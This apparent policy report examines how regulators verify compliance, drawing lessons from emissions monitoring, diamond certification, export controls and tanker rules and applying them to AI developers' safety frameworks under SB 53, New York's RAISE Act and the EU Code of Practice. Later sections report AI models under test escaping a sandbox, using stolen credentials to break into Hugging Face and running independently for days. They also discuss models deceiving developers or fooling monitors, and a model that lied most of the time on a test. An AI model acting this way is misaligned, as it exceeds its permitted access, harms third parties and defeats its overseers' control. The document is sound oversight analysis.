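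| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value the plant must report | In the example | Tons per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after | 400 ppm | 1.0 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | Level exceeded in one recent hour in ten, or the before-and-after average if higher | 440 ppm | 1.1 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after | 400 ppm | 1.0 |
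| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | Level exceeded in one recent hour in twenty, or the before-and-after average if higher | 480 ppm | 1.2 |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest recent level | 600 ppm | 1.5 |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 1,000 ppm | 2.5 |

If the operator switches the monitor off for 100 hours of normal running, the unit emits 100 tons but the operator must report 110. At $300 an allowance, about the price in 2004, the 10 extra allowances cost $3,000. Each gap also lowers the monitor's availability. Once the monitor has missed more than 438 hours in a year of continuous running, another 100-hour gap requires 120 allowances. That rises to 150 beyond 876 missed hours and 250 beyond 1,752.

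The operator can still gain if the unit is dirtier than usual during the gap. With worse coal, it might emit 125 tons in those 100 hours and report only 110. A gap of a few hours is more tempting, because the plant then reports the level from just before and after. But this works for at most about a tenth of the unit's hours, because once the monitor is available less than 90% of the time, the plant must report the recent peak for even the shortest gap. The coal deliveries also leave records elsewhere, and failing to monitor is itself a violation. In 2006, EPA could seek penalties of up to $32,500 a day for it.

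Operators have the most reason to switch off the emissions monitor at a plant with a scrubber, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide from the gas, because emissions can rise tenfold when the scrubber fails. When monitoring data are missing, the plant must have separate operating data showing that the scrubber was working. Otherwise it must report the maximum potential concentration of sulphur dioxide in untreated gas. An operator who switches off the monitor to hide a broken scrubber will therefore usually report more than the plant emitted.

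Gaps in the data are rare. EPA (2021) analysed 181 million operating hours from 2015 to 2019 and found that 99.4% of the data were valid measurements. The harshest group of substitute values made up about 0.25%. The cost of allowances cannot fully explain this record, because sulphur dioxide allowances sold for less than a dollar at EPA's auctions in those years. The same monitors also serve programmes with more expensive allowances, and the audits and the legal duty to monitor probably matter too.

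A harsh default for missing data also needs exceptions. EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions* records that in April 2020 the agency temporarily changed its substitute-data rules for plants whose accuracy tests the pandemic had delayed. Without the change, plants with working monitors could have had to report inflated emissions because testers could not travel.

### Europe's verifiers and default values

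The EU Emissions Trading System, which puts a price on carbon dioxide and some other greenhouse gases, leaves more of the checking to private firms. A national authority first approves each installation's monitoring plan, which sets out what the operator will measure, how, and how precisely. Most operators calculate their emissions from the fuel and materials they use. Each operator must report its emissions for the previous year by 31 March. Before then, an accredited verifier must check the report against the plan and the operator's records. The operator pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest.

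Operators surrender their allowances by 30 September. An operator that falls short pays a penalty of €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and still owes the missing allowances.

An outside verifier examines every European report each year, whereas EPA audits only some plants closely. EPA can manage without verifiers largely because plants send it hourly figures in a standard format that software can check. European authorities receive less detail, so they need someone to check the records behind each annual total.

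European rules also count missing evidence against the operator. If the operator does not submit a satisfactory verified report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, meaning one that is unlikely to be too low. When a stack monitor's concentration data has a gap, the operator must fill it with the year's average plus two standard deviations. If the average is 400 ppm and the standard deviation is 50 ppm, the operator must use 500 ppm, even if only one hour is missing.

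The EU's carbon border levy applies to emissions from factories that European officials cannot easily visit. Since January 2026 it has covered certain imported goods, including steel, cement and aluminium. An importer can declare a factory's actual emissions only if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise it uses a default value, normally based on the exporting country's average for that product plus a mark-up. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

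Suppose steelmakers in one country emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel on average, so the default for 2026 is 2.2. A mill that emits 1.5 has a good reason to supply verified figures. A mill that emits 3 is better off supplying nothing, because the importer then declares 0.8 tonnes less per tonne of steel than the mill emitted. Even the 30% mark-up raises the default to only 2.6.

A default slightly above the average thus gives the cleanest producers a reason to submit evidence, but lets the dirtiest look cleaner by withholding it. The default would have to be close to the worst plausible level, like the American maximum potential concentration, to leave no producer with a reason to withhold evidence. But an honest small producer that could not afford a verifier would then look far dirtier than it is.

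### Diamond certificates and end-use checks

Emissions schemes can trace a reported figure back to a monitor or a fuel meter, but the Kimberley Process relies mainly on certificates. Governments launched it in 2003 to keep the market free of conflict diamonds, which are rough stones that rebel groups sell to finance wars. The exporting government certifies that a parcel contains no conflict diamonds and seals it in a tamper-resistant container. Other members refuse parcels without a certificate.

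A customs officer can see whether the seal on a diamond shipment is intact, but usually can't tell from the stones where they were mined. The exporting government often depends on what dealers tell it, and many diamonds come from small diggings with few records. Other members of the scheme may visit to review the government's controls, but only if it agrees.

The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds, can catch a false declaration when a country's exports don't match its known sources of diamonds. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. Smugglers are much harder to catch when they add so few diamonds that a country's total still looks plausible. UN experts reported in 2006 that diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, then under a UN embargo, were entering the legal trade through Ghana, where officials certified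 them as conflict-free. The certificates made these diamonds easier to sell than they would have been without the scheme.

Export controls have a similar weakness. Before a government licenses the sale of sensitive equipment, the exporter describes the goods and the buyer usually states in writing what it will use them for. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Its export papers described a simpler model, and Japanese officials accepted them. Western governments learned of the sale after an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it in 1985.

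In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer's premises, before granting a licence or after the goods ship, to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. They can visit only a small share of buyers, and in some countries they need the host government's cooperation. For years China could delay checks with little consequence for the buyers.

Since October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, the US Commerce Department can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which in most cases means that exporters need a licence they are unlikely to get. By December 2022 officials had completed enough checks to take about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List, and they moved nine Russian companies, which they still could not check,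 to the Entity List. The timing suggests that the new policy persuaded China to cooperate. However, a check only shows where the goods are on the day of the visit, and the buyer can move them afterwards.

### Gaming the monitor

Direct measurement can also mislead if a party with something to hide knows when it will happen. American counties must meet federal limits on particles in the air, and those that fail face costly restrictions on industry and may lose highway funds. To save money, the EPA has let many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes in advance.

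Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that sampled the air one day in six. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference would point to the monitoring schedule as the cause. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. This gap did not appear near sites that sampled every day, and it disappeared where a one-day-in-six site closed.

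The average effect was small, about the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. Each measurement could be correct while the sample as a whole made the air look cleaner than it was.

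More frequent checks helped. Zou found no significant gap at sites that sampled one day in three, though these sites also showed signs of gaming when no daily monitor was nearby. The obstacle to more frequent sampling is cost. In EPA's 1993 figures, a site that sampled daily cost about $41,000 a year, while one that sampled every sixth day cost $21,000. Unannounced random dates would also make gaming harder without requiring more samples, but EPA considered them too costly to administer.

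Local agencies run these monitors, so they can also create an unmonitored day by switching one off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped when local governments forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

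EPA's inspector general found a related pattern in 2025. Soot levels were about 4% higher when some daily monitors were down, and 9% higher at sites that took samples one day in three, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). A heatwave could both raise pollution and break equipment, so this does not prove intent. But the rules for these sites encourage abuse, because a missing day usually drops out of the average as long as enough valid days remain. A power plant, by contrast, has to fill the gap with an unfavourable number.

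In China the falsification was more direct. City officials, whose promotion depended partly on air quality, used to collect the readings and pass them to the central government, which did not validate them. The officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government had stations send their data automatically in real time, but kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across).

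*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported PM10 levels just before and after monitoring was automated at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, while satellite readings showed no jump. The earlier reports had therefore shown only about two-thirds of the true level. In a separate analysis of 74 cities, 33 had clearly under-reported, and under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted places.

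Officials kept manipulating the readings after monitoring was automated. They sprayed water near sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to private operators that it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to award other contracts to their assigned operator. After a city awarded such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but the pollution measured by satellite did not.

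### Missing evaluation records at an AI developer

When a regulator counts missing evidence against the company that should have reported it, the company gains much less by losing it. A regulator could apply this principle to an AI developer's evaluations. Suppose a company's safety framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use it widely, and the company cannot produce a result for one model. The regulator could presume that the company broke its promise by never running the test, unless the company shows otherwise. It could go further and treat the model as if it had crossed the danger threshold. The company would then have to apply the safeguards that its framework reserves for such models until it completed the test.

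The stricter rule is closer to the maximum potential concentration, and it gives better incentives. Suppose a bad result would delay a model by three months, while a missing result would bring a $1 million fine. A company that values those three months at more than $1 million is better off if the bad result disappears. If a missing result brings the same delay as a bad one, the company gains nothing by losing it.

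Such a rule could be fairer to AI developers than to power plants, because a developer that has kept a model's weights can rerun a test, while a plant cannot remeasure its past emissions. An honest company with a corrupted log could therefore clear the model fairly quickly. A late test would not show that the company knew the result before staff began using the model, however, so the company might still have broken its commitment on timing.

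The main limit is that someone must know a record is missing. EPA can tell from a unit's fuel use and electricity output that it was running, even if the emissions monitor was off. An AI regulator would need an independent list of models to notice a missing record.

The default would also be only as strict as the company's own framework. EPA, by contrast, derives its worst case from the fuel, so the plant has less room to choose a convenient number.

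Harsh defaults also give companies more reason to invent records. The Acid Rain Program counters this with reference gases, cross-checks and signed reports. Before monitoring was automated, Chinese cities could write down a lower figure. An AI regulator would need similar protection, such as tamper-evident test logs.

A regulator also doesn't yet know how many gaps to expect in an honest AI developer's evaluation records. EPA used past data on monitor reliability to set its availability levels. IISD's *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (2026) recommends introducing carbon-pricing systems in stages, partly so that early data can inform the caps and thresholds. An AI regulator could likewise collect evaluation records for a year before penalizing gaps. It might then let a company rerun the first missing test and apply the harsher presumption only to repeated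 or unexplained gaps.

California's SB 53 contains no such presumption, so the Attorney General would have to prove that a company had skipped a promised test. State evidence law lets a court draw conclusions against a party that wilfully suppressed evidence, but this rule is little help if the company never made a record. Legislators could add the presumption, or a developer could state in its own framework that it will treat any model without a full set of results as above the threshold. The state could then enforce that promise like any other in the framework.

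## Turning a published commitment into a claim that can be checked

A regulator can fault a developer for a missing record only if the developer's commitment was specific enough that following it would leave one. The wording of a commitment therefore limits what anyone can verify. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from oil pollution at sea, where governments imposed two differently worded duties on the same tankers.

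### Oil tankers: limits at sea and equipment in port

After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons of oil on an average tanker, had stuck to the tank walls, and captains pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes how MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, limited this practice. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge could not leave visible oil. Farther out, a captain could discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total for a voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which for the average tanker is less than 7 tons, about a sixtieth of the oil left in its tanks.

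A government could catch a breach of the first two limits only if it had an aircraft or a ship nearby while the tanker was pumping. Inspectors at the next loading port could detect a breach of the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to check because the pollution washed up elsewhere.

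MARPOL also required large tankers built after 1982 to have separate ballast tanks, which never hold oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older ships needed at least one of the two. Separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 a voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. But an inspector in any port could see whether a ship had them.

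Owners complied with the equipment rules far better than captains complied with the discharge limits. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites Mitchell's finding that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978, while compliance with the later rule on separate tanks was "almost perfect". Those figures come from different decades, but *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) also compares the two kinds of rule over the same period and in the same countries. Both gave the industry strong financial reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

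The equipment made compliance visible, but it also prevented much of the pollution directly, because a tanker with separate ballast tanks has no oily ballast to dump. Downs and colleagues put more weight on sanctions. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. The tanker case supports writing duties so that compliance leaves evidence an inspector can check, but visibility might have achieved little without the threat of detention.

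An AI developer's promise to "manage cyber risk responsibly" is even harder to check than a discharge limit. A promise to hold a signed test report before every release is easier to check, more like the equipment rule. Officials know when a public release happens, as they do with a port call, and can ask for the report then. They would not know when to ask about an internal deployment unless the developer had to announce it.

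### One clause, seven claims

Suppose a framework contains the following sentence, with the words that give the developer room to escape in bold:

Before each **external release** we **test** for **dangerous** cyber capability, and above **the threshold** we do not release without **safeguard S**.

The sentence does not define any of the bold terms, name a responsible person or set a date for the safeguard. The table turns it into seven claims about an invented model, each of which an official could check against the company's records.

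| Element | How the developer could escape | A claim that an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Call early access for some customers a "preview", or a new model an "update" | Nobody outside the company had access to this version before 10 March |
| Test | Use an easy test, or test an earlier version | The company ran a named set of 40 hacking tasks on the released version, with 16 attempts at each |
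| Threshold | Choose the threshold after seeing the score | On 1 March, before testing, the company set the threshold at 20 solved tasks |
| Decision | Treat a high score as one factor among many | The model solved 33 tasks, so the company classified it as above the threshold |
| Safeguard | Count a partial or planned version of S | S covered every outside user from the moment of release |
| Date | Finish the test or the safeguard late | The test ended on 3 March, S went live on 9 March and the release followed on 10 March |
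| Responsible person | Spread the decision so widely that nobody answers for it | The head of safety signed the release decision on 9 March |

If the system logs show that S went live on 12 March, it was two days late and the company broke its promise. An official can establish this without judging how dangerous the model was or how well S works.

The number of attempts allowed per task can decide the result. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks in a single attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about four, well below a threshold of 20. With 16 independent attempts, its chance of solving a given task at least once is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so it will solve about 33, far above the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a set of cyber tests in which a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

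Which version of the model was tested also matters. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of the same model. That is a sensible way to get results before a launch, but an official would still need to know what changed after the test.

A commitment can also be too precise, because tests go out of date. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced a new type of cyber test, removed trivial tasks from another and repeatedly added harder scenarios. A framework that prescribed one test for several years would soon require a pointless test. Instead, a company could promise to record the test, the threshold and the number of attempts in a dated annex before each round of testing. These details could then change with every model, but the company could not choose them after seeing the score.

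### GPT-5.3-Codex and a missing condition

In February 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework showed how much can depend on a few words. The framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

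Under the framework, a High rating triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. OpenAI monitored internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not in real time. In the system card it published with the model on 5 February, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

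In a note in the same document, OpenAI explained why it thought it did not need such safeguards yet. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could think every model rated High in cybersecurity required them. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions.

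The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reports the exchange in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

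OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process, and that it had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure the ability indirectly, or in the judgement of internal experts.

OpenAI's position on the wording is weak because it admitted that the text could support the stricter reading. Drafts and messages from before the release might show whether its staff had understood the rule more narrowly. Even if they had, an official would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this. The system card reports no evidence of the autonomy a model would need to escape or sabotage research, but it also describes the cyber results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". American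 government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If the framework had stated which assumption to make when no reliable test exists, there would have been much less to dispute.

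The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Five months later, the same safeguard came into question again after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems and reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were now required even under OpenAI's interpretation. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

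The July incident exposed another disputed phrase. Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in would qualify.

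The document's legal status can be unclear. Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's commitments as legally binding under California law, while the July article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. An official would first have to establish which document the company published as its framework under SB 53.

### Google's Deep Think update

A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems, was about what triggers new tests. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google had run its published evaluations, had scored 31.1%.

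Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of asking Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The group inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, and that users had therefore been using an unannounced model for seven days.

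The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. The jump in the reasoning score seems material, though a test of abstract puzzles does not directly measure dangerous capabilities. Google may also have run the promised evaluations without publishing the results. To resolve the dispute, an official would need the identifier of the model behind Deep Think on 12 February, the dates of any extra evaluations, and the model version they covered.

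A numerical threshold makes an apparent breach much easier to see. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about which models the rule covered rather than the score.

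### What researchers' scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. Its criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The paper gives a score, with supporting quotations and reasons, for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

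Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher using methods already in use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

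The scores mainly measure how adequate the commitments are, so a company that scores 34% could keep a smaller share of its promises than one that scores 8%. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice. Still, their notes on individual criteria could help a regulator spot promises that are too vague to check.

### Why vague wording pays

Once a law binds a company to its own framework, the company can violate every precise sentence in it. Schwab makes this objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, arguing that the law will reward frameworks designed to avoid findings of non-compliance. California's law, SB 53, creates the same incentive because it also leaves the content to the developer. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB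 53.

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because it was easy to follow.

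Precise commitments can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its competitors did not. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a precise commitment gives a regulator more reason to examine how a company reached a result just below the threshold.

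Vague commitments also carry some risk for the developer, which can be accused of breaking the stricter reading of an ambiguous sentence, as OpenAI was. Precise wording lets a company prove that it complied, which is most useful where the regulator is likely to ask for proof.

The Code of Practice leaves less room for vagueness than SB 53. Its signatories choose their own risk levels, but they commit to defining those levels in measurable terms based on what their models can do, describing the safeguards each level would require, and assigning responsibility for managing the risks.

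The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define best practice. That is a good argument against writing a particular hacking test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring every commitment to state its trigger, test, threshold, decision rule, safeguard, deadline and responsible person, since the developer could still decide what each of these should be.

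### Changing the text before breaking it

A developer can also avoid a breach by amending its framework first. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the state to approve the change, and it does not forbid a weaker framework. Johnston described the developer's duty as little more than adopting a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed", and not violating it or lying about it.

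Suppose the company in the earlier example gets its score of 33 on 3 March, but safeguard S will not be ready until May. On 5 March it raises the threshold from 20 to 35, and on 10 March it releases the model without S. It has until 4 April to publish the change. The company could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release, even though the public could still read only the old version.

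The Code of Practice makes such a change easier to trace. Signatories record how and why they changed the framework, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it. In the example, the AI Office might receive the text on 12 March, two days after the release. It could then compare the dates of the change and the test and see that the company had moved the threshold after learning the score.

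Stelling and colleagues found several cases in which companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They warned that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a retreat from a reasonable adaptation when a company keeps no log of changes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the company could drop it without breaching or amending its legal framework.

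OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar effect to an amendment, although the company presented it as a clarification. On the day OpenAI released the model, the note added a condition to the safeguard that would otherwise have covered it.

Legislators could require a company to judge each model by the version of the framework in force when testing began, unless a later version is stricter. Developers could still correct mistakes and update their tests, but they couldn't rewrite a promise to fit a result. In the example, the threshold of 35 would apply only to the next model, and the company would have to finish S before releasing this one.

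## What developers must report, and what makes a false report risky

A regulator that knows which version of a framework covered a model still has to find out what the company did. The easiest evidence to get is in the reports that the law requires companies to file without a request. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. Officials can only verify claims that a company has had to make, so what they can check depends largely on what each report must contain and who receives it.

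### What goes to whom, and when

The table lists the main reporting duties under SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| Report | Main content | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | The public | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
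| Internal-use summary (California, New York) | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new oversight office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
| Critical safety incident (California) | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
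| Critical safety incident (New York) | Same as California | New York's oversight office | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |
| Registration (New York) | Company names, addresses, main owners, contacts | New York's oversight office | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years | List of registered companies |
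| Model notification (EU) | That a model meets the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks | List of models |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Evaluations, safeguards, and reasons for going ahead | AI Office | When the model goes on the EU market; the full version may follow up to 15 business days later | Summary, where needed |
| Serious incident (EU Code) | What happened, the harm, the model's role, the response | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution | No |

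The most useful part of a transparency report for checking implementation is the summary of "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework for that model. A developer can put all this in its system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model. But the law requires only summaries, so the developer does not have to give the date of a test or identify the version it tested.

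The internal-use summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. But it might then be accused of breaking its own framework, which it must follow and which must describe how it assesses this risk. In California the company can choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, while in New York the office must agree to one.

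Companies registering in New York must name their owners and three people to contact. A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act does not require a list of the company's models, but the office can request additional information on the form, and it would be sensible to request such a list. The EU already collects something similar, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that a model will meet it, which may be well before release. Providers supply this information themselves, so officials can't be sure it is complete, but they can compare later reports with it.

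The Model Report goes further than the American reports because the signatory must justify its decision to release the model. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the AI Office can ask what the signatory did about it.

Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must also report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report. The penalty clauses in both state laws apply only to large frontier developers, though, so a smaller company that fails to report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

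### Reporting on models that staff use

Neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice specifies what a company should disclose about internal deployment, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They propose a list of disclosures for models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. The proposal also covers models that the public can use. A definition limited to unreleased models would leave out a public model that also rewrites the company's training code.

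The proposed disclosures fall under capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A developer would report its models' scores on a few public tests of AI research ability, and the share of its computing used to run models internally. It would say how long models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. It would also list the uses it prohibits and say roughly how many employees have access to the models.

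Some of these answers would be easy to check. If a company reports that experts review 90% of changes to its training systems, an official can compare that figure with the code-review records. A general description of "monitoring" would be much harder to check. The proposed list does not include the date when staff first gained access to each model or the date of each promised test, and a regulator would also need both to check implementation.

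Companies have reasons to resist these disclosures, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge could reveal a new training run well before release, push competitors to speed up their own research, or help an attacker or a misaligned model evade safeguards. The researchers suggest that companies publish short summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. Companies would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. SB 53's summaries are already confidential, so secrecy is a weak reason to omit this information from them.

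### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition has four parts, and developers must report an event that fits any of them.

One part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, this part would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the stolen copy. The chapter on whistleblowers in AGORA's text of SB 53 has a broader version that also counts property damage, but that version only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

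Another part covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. On the most natural reading, this part therefore applies only after harm on that scale has occurred. The state would probably have heard about such an event before the report arrived.

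The definition also includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Neither law defines "loss of control", but it must cause death or injury to count, which excludes most of the cases that have worried the public in 2026.

Only the part on deception requires no actual harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

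KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident to California. The first is that the break-in killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and the second is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text clearly supports the first reason, but the second is doubtful because the exclusion appears only in the part on deception and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and according to KQED, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment.

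A better argument against reporting under the deception part is that the models got out by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer. They also used stolen credentials, which is closer to deception, but they used them to break into Hugging Face, and the law refers to deception "against the frontier developer". A lawyer could counter that an intruder that hides from monitoring deceives whoever is watching. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

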